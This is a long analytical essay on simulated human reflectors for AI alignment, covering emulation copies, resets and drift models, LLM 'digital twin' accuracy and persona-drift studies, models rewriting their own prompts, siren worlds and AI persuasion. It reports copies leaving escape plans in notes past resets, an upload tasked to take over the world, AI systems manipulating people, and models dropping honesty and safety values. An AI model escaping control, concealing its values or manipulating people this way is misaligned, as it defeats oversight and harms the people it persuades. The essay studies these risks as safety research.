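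Hanson conceded that the workers doing a given range of tasks would probably all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it somewhat easier to agree. Some readers on LessWrong thought this understated the change, since nobody today can copy a person's values accurately. Another reader argued that the parts of a large system would pool their knowledge instead of evolving separately. Pooling knowledge would help, but copies can share everything they have seen and still disagree about how much it matters.

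Hanson's case for contracts seems strong on the economics, but it helps much less with reflection. A contract can get two diverged copies of Ines to work together, but it doesn't settle which of them has reached the conclusion Ines would have wanted to reach.

### How long would copies stay loyal?

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one human a clan, and expects its members to trust each other more than families or identical twins do today. "Spurs", copies that start work in the morning and end or retire by evening, would do most of the work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but give up the chance to learn from what they do. Hanson expects emulations to think of a spur's end as something they chose not to remember rather than a death. He also expects minds that keep running to become less flexible with experience, until after a few subjective centuries they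 can't compete with younger ones. If he is right, a single reflector who never resets may eventually stop learning anyway.

Clans would have to work to stay united. In a passage from the book that fellow economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that copies carrying out a common plan will feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will come to see themselves as different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and focus on shared early memories instead of recent opinions. Caplan doubts that clans would form, because he expects emulations to be "robot-like" and to identify with their owners' interests. If Hanson is right, clan loyalty would make copies less useful as reflectors, because they would have a motive to hide the disagreements that the laboratory most needs to know about.

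Participants in a LessWrong discussion predicted how they would treat copies of themselves. One expected to cooperate with them for a long time but to become less generous, since he would remember what he gave up for each favour and another copy would remember the benefit. Another could imagine telling himself that he had worked harder than his copies and deserved a little extra. A third planned to sign a contract as soon as he woke up as a copy, under which he would forfeit his life savings if he treated the others selfishly. Copies may well still agree about politics long after they start to quarrel over money. This is somewhat reassuring for a scheme in which they are consulted only about the distant future, but they might also quarrel over deletion, since it affects them personally.

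People may also be wrong about what they would accept. *your clone wants to kill you because you assumed too much* argues that we imagine our copies as idealized versions of ourselves who would willingly die for the greater good. In the fantasy novel *Mother of Learning*, the hero's magical copies feel differently about being temporary once they are the temporary ones. People often misjudge how they will feel in an unfamiliar position, though a novel isn't evidence about emulations. A commenter adds that if the original has all the legal rights and the copy has none, each has reason to fear the other and to strike first. The commenter suggests announcing the copy's existence publicly and sharing those rights with it.

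A laboratory could look for someone who really doesn't mind deletion, but such a person may be unusual in other ways. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld expects competition to select strongly against emulations who refuse to make short-lived copies. He thinks this might lead to a morality that gives weight to clans but not to individuals, though he regards all such predictions as very uncertain. A reflector chosen for not minding deletion might bring a similar outlook to questions about how much one life matters.

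### A toy model of drift

Suppose a copy's position on one value, such as how much of the future should go to animals, is a number that starts at zero and moves 1 unit up or down at random each day. The numbers are invented, but this toy model shows which kinds of drift each remedy can reduce.

As in the QACI example, the typical displacement from random changes grows with the square root of time, so after 100 days it is √100 = 10 units. Two independent copies will typically be √(100 + 100), or about 14, units apart. Averaging 100 independent copies reduces the typical error to 10 ÷ √100 = 1 unit.

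The copies might also share a push of 0.2 units a day, always in the same direction, perhaps because they have all read the same persuasive book or run on software with the same faulty learning rule. The push is small compared with a day's random movement, but after 100 days it has moved every copy, and therefore the average, by 20 units. The gaps between copies are no larger than they would be without the push, but comparing the copies with the saved state would reveal it.

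Resetting every 10 days limits both kinds of movement. Just before a reset, the random displacement is typically √10, or about 3, and the push has added only 2.

| Arrangement | Typical random displacement | Displacement from the shared push |
|---|---|---|
| One copy after 100 days | 10 | 20 |
| Average of 100 independent copies after 100 days | 1 | 20 |
| One copy, just before a 10-day reset | 3 | 2 |
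| Average of 100 independent copies, just before a 10-day reset | 0.3 | 2 |

Averaging works this well only if the copies are independent. If they all share even a tenth of the variance in their random movement, averaging 100 of them after 100 days leaves a typical error of 3.3 instead of 1. In *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson suggests that copies might deliberately keep their lives similar, even watching the same films and eating the same dinners, so that each could learn more from what happens to the others. He notes that copies who are too similar would learn nothing from each other.

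Resets, like the fresh copies in QACI, limit learning as well as corruption. Resetting saves Ines from going 20 units astray if the push comes from a manipulator, but it keeps her close to a prejudice for as long as the process runs if the push comes from evidence that is slowly correcting it. The day of the scan also matters a great deal, because if Ines was frightened that day, every copy will start out frightened. One LessWrong reader who was willing to volunteer for resets sensibly wanted to be in a good mood at the main reset point.

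### Passing on a book

The obvious compromise is to reset the person and keep her notes. In a proposal on LessWrong, designers upload a "Gandhi-Einstein", someone both very ethical and scientifically brilliant, and run the copy at enormous speed. Its mission is to take over the world and make AI safe for the world. The copy returns to its original state after every subjective hour, and it can leave information for its successor only in a virtual book or library.

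One reader asked how anybody could know that an hour was short enough to prevent drift. Another replied that an hour certainly gives less opportunity for drift than a thousand years. That is true, but an hour is also little time to read. At 250 words a minute, a copy can read 15,000 words in that time. If every copy adds a 500-word note, reading thirty notes takes the whole hour. After that, somebody has to condense the notes, and whoever does so decides which of the earlier copies' doubts to leave out.

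A longer interval before the reset gives each copy more time to work. One participant suggested a week, as in the QACI example, where reading a note about the pig farm was a poor substitute for visiting it. If a note could affect its reader as strongly as the visit affected its writer, the writer's change of values would survive the reset.

Notes can carry other things past a reset too. A copy might decide that it hates being reset and leave its successors a plan for escaping. The answer on LessWrong was to choose someone who is willing to be reset and will stay willing for at least an hour. But if one copy in 100,000 changed its mind within the hour, a million subjective hours would include about ten rebels, each able to leave a message for readers with exactly the same temperament. A critic pointed out that the designers can't solve this by inspecting the book alone, since a copy that acts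 on the world can leave information there as well.

Several participants considered the idea monstrous. One saw each reset as a killing and the scheme as mass murder, and another agreed but would consider it if everyone else's life were at stake. A third compared a reset to losing some memories under anaesthetic. They disagreed about the same question of survival that Shulman raised, and the volunteer's answer to it doesn't settle it for the copies.

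### Stored minds as judges

A saved mind can also stay in storage until somebody needs its opinion. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years. Writing preserves too little of what people think to show, for example, what the Bible's writers would have said about technologies they never imagined. An institution with stored minds could start one up, explain a new dilemma and ask for its view. The minds might be emulations of the founders or AI systems trained to understand the founders' purposes. Error-correcting codes and backups in many places would keep the files intact.

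A newly started judge hasn't drifted, but she may not understand the question. Suppose an institution wakes Ines after five hundred years to decide whether two minds that have merged should have one vote or two. She has to learn what merging is like, why people do it and what happened when they voted under other rules. If this takes 100 days, then in the toy model her typical random displacement is back at 10 before she has answered anything, and any shared push in the lessons has moved her by 20.

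*AGI and Lock-in* proposes waking many copies, giving them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss the case. Some copies could also advise on how to inform the others. This should weaken the influence of any single summary, though a bias common to all the available accounts of the changed world would still affect every copy.

The same techniques would also block changes the founders would have welcomed. If some argument regularly leads copies to abandon their original views, a cautious institution could stop showing it to them, and a very cautious one could end philosophy altogether. Its values might then survive for a very long time even if they were incoherent, because nobody would examine them. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows that moral inquiry may lead everyone to similar values. In that case, an institution could keep different values only by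 refusing to inquire, even though inquiry is a reflector's purpose.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines software that could return a virtual community and everyone in it to an earlier state whenever someone new took power or a different religion became dominant. He finds this disturbing, but adds that the same power could permanently protect human rights. Protecting a right against a coup is a reasonable use of a reset, but using one to undo a religious conversion assumes that the community's founders already knew which religion was right.

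### Letting the saved state change

A laboratory could instead update the saved state in stages. It would let Ines reflect for a year, review the result, and either save the new Ines as the next starting point or go back to the old one. Shulman's workers do this with skills when they save a new state after studying for a job. Doing it with values would let Ines grow, and the laboratory could still discard a year's changes if it judged them bad.

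How far Ines can move from her starting point depends on who reviews the changes. Suppose a reviewer accepts any change of up to 3 units. If the most recently approved Ines is always the reviewer, ten 3-unit changes in the same direction can take her 30 units from where she began, as in ARC's chain of delegates. If the original Ines reviews every stage, the total can never exceed 3 units. The laboratory can loosen the original's standard, but then it has to decide how far Ines may go, which was one of the questions it wanted her to answer.

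The Ines under review also has a stake in the result. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning one's future values and following one's current ones, which gives an artificial agent a motive to manipulate the learning. A copy who has come to care deeply about animals, and who knows that Friday's review will decide who succeeds her, has a similar motive to choose carefully what the reviewers read. Armstrong's example of an "indifferent" agent avoids the problem. Engineers might be able to build that indifference into an artificial agent, but a scanned person already cares about who she will become.

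Unchanged copies could supervise changed ones throughout. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an arrangement in which a researcher studies a topic for a long time while copies who spend much less time on it approve each of her insights. The institution would suspect drift if the researcher's wishes plainly contradicted the original values, or if her judgment depended on something she considered irrelevant, such as the order in which she heard the arguments. It would also suspect drift if a short but accurate summary of her views convinced a less-informed copy that she had broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Other AI systems could search for such summaries.

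These checks should catch crude corruption, such as a copy who has decided to seize power for herself. They are much worse at recognizing moral discovery, because an unchanged Ines may reject a view that she would rightly hold after seeing the evidence. A system that searches for the most alarming accurate summary will make that mistake more likely. A fuller explanation would be fairer, but it would expose the reviewer to whatever changed the researcher.

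Hanson's book describes a method that might limit that exposure. Two short-lived copies go into a sealed "safe", talk freely, and send out only a one-bit answer, yes or no. Ines could put an unchanged copy inside with a changed one, let the unchanged copy hear everything, and learn only whether that copy was persuaded. A dangerous idea would then have little chance of spreading beyond the safe. But a copy who answers "yes" has also changed by the time she answers, and her answer doesn't show whether she was persuaded by a good argument or by manipulation.

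Karnofsky suggests a gentler arrangement, in which people send out copies to study philosophical questions in depth and report back. The original can see how copies with different training and experiences came to different opinions, and she can take her time over their reports. She could also send a copy to meditate for several years, then try it herself if the copy liked the results. This has an advantage over both a single long run and a fixed reset, because someone who hasn't yet changed sets the pace of change. As with QACI's notes, it works best for findings that she can check herself. If a copy reports only that several years of meditation made the question look different, she has to either trust a copy whose values may have changed or spend the years meditating herself, after which the next reviewer will have to judge whether to trust her.

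## Language models that imitate particular people

Nobody has emulated a person, but researchers already get language models to answer questions as particular living people would. These imitations predict what someone would say without reproducing what happens in their brain. They are the only simulated people whose answers anyone can compare with the real person's. Most are built by social scientists, who call them "digital twins" and hope to use them to try out surveys and experiments without recruiting participants each time.

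### Building a twin

The usual method doesn't require training the model. Researchers collect a record of a person, put it in the model's prompt with an instruction to imitate her, and ask a question whose answer they left out of the record. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 people 500 questions each, covering personality, reasoning, money and background.

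Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples. Park and colleagues trained an open model on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. Wyeth's route to uploads would go much further by training a new network on one person's behaviour and brain readings.

Any record leaves out a lot, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a lossy representation by design. The model fills the gaps by inference. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on general knowledge about people.

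### How close the answers come

People don't always agree with themselves, so Park and colleagues asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

| Method of prediction | Answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 |
| Everyone gives the sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
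| Model with demographic details only | 60.4 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4 |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuned model with the interview and survey answers | 75.2 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 |

The 2024 version of the study became known for finding that twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its interview twins score 69.4 ÷ 79.5, or 87 per cent, by the same method. But predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent without using any information about individuals. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency the twins close. Interview twins close (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or half, of the gap, and adding survey answers raises this to two-thirds.

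Interviews and surveys didn't help the twins predict people's choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. This could also be a problem for a reflector, because its conclusions are supposed to express what the person wants and not just how she likes to describe herself.

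Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Models given only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers helped more with predicting how people differ from one another. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic details alone. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

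Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how twins can look accurate while capturing so little about the individual. Suppose people rate a new animal-welfare law at 60 out of 100 on average, and Ines rates it at 85. A twin that answers 60 is only 25 points off but captures nothing about Ines. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and examined only each person's deviation from it. Using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, they estimated that 61 per cent of the variation in these deviations was stable and the rest was noise. Twins accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable part.

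Most of the stable part was specific to a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. Digital twins recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average human answer predicted individuals better than the language model did. Fuller records helped only slightly, newer models did no better, and two fine-tuned models did worse than the originals. A separate study, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), also found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

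These findings conflict less with Park's than they seem to, because results depend heavily on the topic. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins in Ahn's analysis recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation. On 29 questions about other things, they recovered less than 1 per cent. Park's survey questions concern politics, religion and family, which people talk about in interviews. A reflector would also face moral and political questions, so Park's results are probably the better guide to how well a twin would do at first. As she reflected, though, she would move on to questions that neither she nor anyone else had discussed in an interview.

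### Asking the same twin twice

Two runs of the same twin can give different answers even if both simulate the person at the same moment. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated people with real ones who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 per cent of cases. With one open model, people simulated by existing methods did so between two independent runs in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases. A new method reduced this to 7.4 per cent.

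Such noise matters more when later thoughts build on earlier ones. Suppose a line of reflection involves ten yes-or-no judgments, and two runs have an independent 15 per cent chance of differing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. At the human rate of 8.1 per cent, it is 43 per cent. If two runs of Ines's twin reached different conclusions, a laboratory might infer that her values were unsettled when the difference came only from noise in the model. Matching the human rate doesn't fully solve this, because the twin's answers may vary on questions about which Ines is certain.

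### Personas that wear off

Suppose Ines's twin begins a long conversation by giving a tenth of the future to animals and, a hundred exchanges later, gives them nothing. Ines herself might have changed her mind in the same way. But the model may have stopped imitating her and gone back to the answers it usually gives, or its picture of her may have been wrong from the start. Better conditions for reflection might help if the problem is how Ines's values change, but they won't help if the model isn't imitating her.

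One way to investigate is to compare the twin with the same model when it isn't imitating anyone. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, made this comparison with seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than a hundred rounds. Over time, the models' answers to a personality test moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model without a character. This happened faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when they asked the characters about themselves. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the instruction to play the character was still there. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports one proposed explanation, that the opening instruction influences the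 model less as more text follows it.

This pattern is failed imitation, since Lestat has no reason to become more like a helpful assistant. The same failure could be harder to recognize in Ines's twin, because if the model's usual opinions are moderate and well informed, a twin that drifts towards them will seem to be growing wiser.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether personas expressed their assigned values at first and, separately, whether they drifted later. They gave about 1,200 personas the backgrounds of real World Values Survey participants, along with positions on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. Each persona then had about six conversations on subjects such as retirement age and water limits for farmers, and kept summaries of what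 had happened. By the stricter of two standards, only 32 to 45 per cent of personas, depending on the model, expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations. Between 2 and 6 per cent drifted afterwards.

The low drift rate does not show that the personas had the right values, because a persona can hold the wrong ones consistently from the start. The test may also understate later change, because it compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two. The errors also tended away from moderation. At the start, 19.8 per cent of personas had moderate positions on both scales, but by the end only 6.6 to 13.0 per cent did. A laboratory that chose a reflector for her moderation might therefore get a simulation that is less moderate than she is.

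Extra detail about a person can make a model imitate her values less accurately. In a smaller trial with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed facts such as age, country and religion and left only the assigned values. The share of GPT-4o's personas that expressed those values rose from 44 to 71 per cent. The personal details had apparently led the model to rely on stereotypes about such people.

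A model may be especially likely to drift out of character when discussing philosophy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity to see how far they moved from their normal assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to it while coding or writing, and moved furthest away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. A reflector would spend much of her time on philosophy, and if she worked out that she was simulated, some of it would concern her own nature. The experiment tested the models' default character and not an imitated person, so we can only guess that twins would drift in the same kinds of conversation.

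A twin is easy to restart, which makes Shulman's resets look attractive here. A full restart would lose all the work, so software for long tasks usually condenses the conversation into a summary and continues from that. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in long coding sessions and found that this condensing did not reliably undo changes in their character. A changed way of thinking may carry over through the summary, as it may through the notes that Leake's copies leave for one another.

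### Models left to themselves

During a long reflection, a twin would mostly respond to text that it or its copies had written. Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other and reported that they tended towards a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such conversations recalls that they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended up, but basically all followed the same path. One suggested explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies, and the exaggeration compounds.

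Ko and Geiping then had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a point in a space where texts with similar content and style lie close together. The debates began in a shared region, but each model's debates ended in a region specific to that model. The debates ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated some of them from three random starting points, and when they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. When two different models debated, each tended to shift the other's replies towards its own region, and some models had a much stronger effect than others.

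These regions reflect the models' conversational style at least as much as their beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that moral conclusions converge in the same way. But it should change how a laboratory interprets agreement between runs. If ten runs of Ines's twin reach the same conclusion, she may hold a very stable view, or the model may produce that conclusion whoever it imitates. To tell which, the laboratory could run twins of people who disagree with her. If those twins reach the same conclusion, the choice of person has made little difference, and the agreement is evidence about the model.

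The closest thing to a comparison of values before and after prolonged reflection involves models' own values rather than those of an imitated person. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves. Each model started with a blank prompt, drafted a version, and tested it in conversations, then either adopted it and continued or marked the process as finished. Some runs had no goal, while others told the model to make itself happier or better.

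Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, starting with the first version. But in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) disappeared from a later version. Separate runs of the same model also ended with different lists of values. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models.

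Some of the losses may affect only the wording of the prompt. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but the model may be as helpful as before. New wording didn't always have a visible effect. In one run, GPT-4o went through 101 versions of its prompt without ever declaring that it had finished. When a blind judge compared answers from 20 pairs of consecutive versions, it couldn't reliably prefer one in any pair.

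Models also differed greatly in when they stopped. Both Claude models always declared that they had finished, usually within a few rounds, while GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. Gemini 3 Pro, told to become happier, called itself the Weaver, then the Gardener, then the Resonator, and kept returning to identities it had rejected. These differences are another problem for Christiano's reliance on convergence. If Ines's twin stops changing its mind after three rounds, that may be because Claude stops early rather than because Ines would have been satisfied.

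Training a model to reflect can make its views more settled without making them wiser. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on moral arguments that the models themselves rewarded, and they became "decisive but pliable", in the words of the title. A model imitating a particular person could, if it had the same traits, give firm answers and still adopt the assumptions of whoever was asking.

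*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o often considered self-interested values such as power and achievement while reasoning, then left them out of its replies. Socially approved values were more likely to be included, possibly because developers train models to give acceptable answers. A model imitating an ambitious person might therefore seem to become kinder through reflection when it had only left her self-interested values out of its answer.

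### No record of what people conclude

To test a twin's reflection, researchers would need to know what the real person concluded after reflecting. The accuracy studies fall far short of this, since they compare answers given ten days to about four weeks apart. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that even Park's evidence, the strongest available, covers questionnaires and tasks and doesn't follow people over time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes predicting long-term studies as an unsolved problem and identifies only one shared challenge of that kind, on the lives of at-risk children.

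Studies that follow people for decades could supply more data, but they show what happens to people who marry, lose jobs and grow old, not what those people would have concluded in the conditions meant for a reflector. Nobody has reflected for a thousand years, so no model can train on an example of it. Even if Ines spent ten years thinking in ideal conditions, the record would show only one of the many ways those years could have gone.

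A model's accuracy today is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy after long reflection. Suppose two models of Ines both correctly report that she opposes factory farming, but one has inferred that she cares about suffering and the other that she distrusts large companies. They may agree on every question in a survey. But if someone invents a way to farm animals without suffering, only the first will drop the objection. A long reflection would involve many situations like this, and the survey score can't show which model is right about her reasons.

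A designer could skip the simulated years and ask a model what Ines would conclude at the end of them. This avoids the problem of a persona fading during a long conversation, and it is closer to what Christiano's 2012 definition requires of an AI. But the model would still have no examples from which to learn whether such predictions were right.

### How much better could twins get?

Ahn's results could be improved a lot, because most of what twins miss about individuals is stable and the records contain more of it than language models extract. A simple statistical method that used the Twin-2K-500 records accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in people's deviations, about three times as much as the twins did. However, that method, like Park's fine-tuned model, had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. No such answers exist for questions that only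 arise after long reflection.

Fine-tuning can also make imitations steadier. In simulated civic meetings, *Point of Order* (2025) measured how easily each remark could be matched to the right speaker. Between early and late in a session, this changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only been told whom to imitate and 0.080 for fine-tuned models.

A model may even be able to do part of a person's reflection for them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes reflective equilibrium, Rawls's term for revising one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together. It describes algorithms that apply this process to language models, and links the resulting coherence to greater accuracy in theory and in experiments. If Ines's reflection would mostly consist of removing contradictions, a good twin could do much of it for her, though it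 would still have to predict which of two conflicting beliefs she would give up.

The most hopeful possibility is that future models will learn people's reasons as well as their answers. Such a model could use Ines's reasons for objecting to factory farming to predict her response to a kind of farm that doesn't exist yet. Researchers could start testing this now by building twins of several hundred people, having the people study a hard question for a day, a month or a year, and checking whether the twins predicted who would change their minds and in which direction. The twins' predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming that everyone changes by the average amount. If they were about as accurate after a year as after a day, it would be reasonable to give some weight to their predictions for ten years. Trusting their predictions for a thousand years would still require assuming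 that people's minds don't change in new ways after the first ten.

Some uses require only rough predictions of a person's views. Christiano and Leake both want an AI to recognize early on that the person whose reflection defines its goal would hate to see the world destroyed, and current models can predict that about almost anyone. Coherent extrapolated volition also relies mainly on what people have in common, and language models are better at predicting average answers than individual ones. Predicting how much of the future Ines would give to animals is harder, because that depends on how she differs from other people.

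## How a simulated reflector can be corrupted

Random changes in a reflector's values tend to cancel out across many copies, and a fresh start undoes them. Corruption is harder to deal with because it pushes her values in a particular direction and may leave her more confident than before. The cause may be an adversary, a search she started herself, a flaw in how the AI predicts her, or the room the designers put her in.

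### Worlds that win on looks

Suppose Ines is the person in Christiano's 2012 definition, and she uses her computer of unlimited power to search all possible futures for the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Christiano's scheme inspired, explains why this is dangerous.

Armstrong begins with an evil superintelligence that can do harm only by choosing which futures to show a person. Any future she approves comes about. The AI's best move is to design a "siren world", which attracts her irresistibly but contains terrible suffering in details she will never examine. In his example, the world looks wrong and frightening at first but hints at something more. As she explores it, she seems to discover what she has always valued, and each doubt ends up confirming the world's appeal. A future universe is far more complicated than any test she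 could apply to it, so the AI has plenty of room to hide the suffering.

The evil AI is unnecessary, because a search through all possible worlds will reach any such world that an AI could design.

Good worlds may still outnumber siren worlds, since it is easier to be happy than to be miserable and keep up an elaborate pretence. But Armstrong expects "marketing worlds" to beat both. A marketing world is whichever world does best on Ines's tests. Nobody has hidden cruelty in it, but it may be terrible in every respect that the tests miss. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one with a population of independent, happy people and the other with lifelike puppets that can display any feeling. If an observer scores them on how happy their populations appear, the puppets will win. Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem. If Ines reads a summary, runs an automatic check and then looks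 for herself, the winner will be the world best at passing all three.

The more worlds Ines searches, the more likely she is to choose a marketing world. Suppose that one possible world in a billion is a marketing world, and that marketing worlds outscore all the others. If she examines a thousand random worlds and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that she encounters a marketing world is one in a million. If she examines a trillion, she will encounter about a thousand marketing worlds and will choose one of them.

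Armstrong proposes searching fewer worlds or stopping sooner. If one world in a thousand is good enough and Ines takes the first she finds, the chance that it is a marketing world is about one in a million, however many worlds there are. She could also consider only the worlds that real decisions might bring about. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33.6 million (2²⁵) worlds. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that aims to win her approval.

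These methods mean giving up the best worlds, and nobody knows the real proportions. If Ines raises her standard until only one world in a hundred million passes, a tenth of those that pass will be marketing worlds. She also has to know about the danger before she starts. Armstrong had thought of some of these problems, and he didn't trust an idealized person to notice them before altering herself. Designers can warn a volunteer only about problems that someone has already thought of, such as siren worlds.

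One commenter didn't see how he could be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me", since nobody can simulate whole universes. That is a fair reply for a real person, but Ines's computer can simulate them. She could also be corrupted without searching through universes. If she asks for the most convincing of a trillion possible essays on animals, she will get the one best at convincing her.

### Arguments as adversarial inputs

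An attacker can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, yet software that normally recognizes animals mistakes the cat for a lorry. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In 2018 Wei Dai argued that human values probably have the same weakness. He had previously compared people to buggy software, which fails in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested a worse problem, that people may behave sensibly only within a small, ill-defined range of situations and badly outside it.

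Even an AI that is sincerely trying to help could push people out of that range. It might give them new powers faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer pleasures that some part of them can't refuse. When it tries to find out what someone likes most, it is in effect searching for adversarial examples. If someone asks it for a moral argument, it might write one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

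Someone could steer a simulated reflector by choosing which unfamiliar moral questions she meets first. Suppose Ines finds that a game on her computer has evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she shut it down? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, whether she ever intends to resume it, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? Wei Dai uses questions like these to show that people can face situations far beyond what their instincts can handle. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere. A reflector with unlimited computing power might well face such questions early.

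Another alignment researcher thought the analogy weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly about whether a situation is strange. Such reasoning has worked far from the conditions in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Instinct can also check reasoning: if someone's grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, she may recoil and reconsider the theory. Wei Dai agreed that reason and instinct check each other, but he doubted that these checks would hold against a manipulator much stronger than a human. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where human manipulators had already succeeded.

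He also thought attackers have an easier job than defenders. An attacker can test a message by checking whether the target accepts it. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would keep out manipulators, but it would also keep out other people Ines might learn from.

### How far AI-written arguments move people

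In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given better instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, as one would expect from Armstrong's argument when persuasion is the only target. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland changed voters' preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do.

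A change of mind can also be an improvement. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model argue with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Measuring only how much people's beliefs change can't distinguish a correction like this from a successful deception.

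*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* doubts that a misaligned AI could easily rely on manipulation, and calls for more research into long-term influence, such as dependence on AI companions. Long-term influence is also the main concern for a reflector. The participants in these experiments had brief conversations and little reason to be on guard. A careful person who expects manipulation might resist much better. But over years of reflection she would also read far more, some of it the product of enormous searches, and each small shift in her views could affect how she judged the next argument. No experiment has lasted long enough to show whether her caution would outweigh the greater exposure.

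### Breaking a message into harmless pieces

Christiano's *universality and security amplification* proposes security amplification as a defence against arguments that act as attacks. It combines many copies of a person into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. The group divides each message into pieces too simple to carry an attack, and no copy sees the whole message.

This requires a measure of simplicity. Suppose Ines picks questions at random, by any harmless method that occurs to her, and let μ(Q) be the chance that she picks question Q. The complexity of Q is

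k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question that she would pick once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. An attack would be a message so peculiar that she would almost never produce it by accident. For example, if the simplest message that could corrupt her had a complexity of 60 bits, and the group could answer anything using pieces of at most 40 bits, no copy would ever receive an attack.

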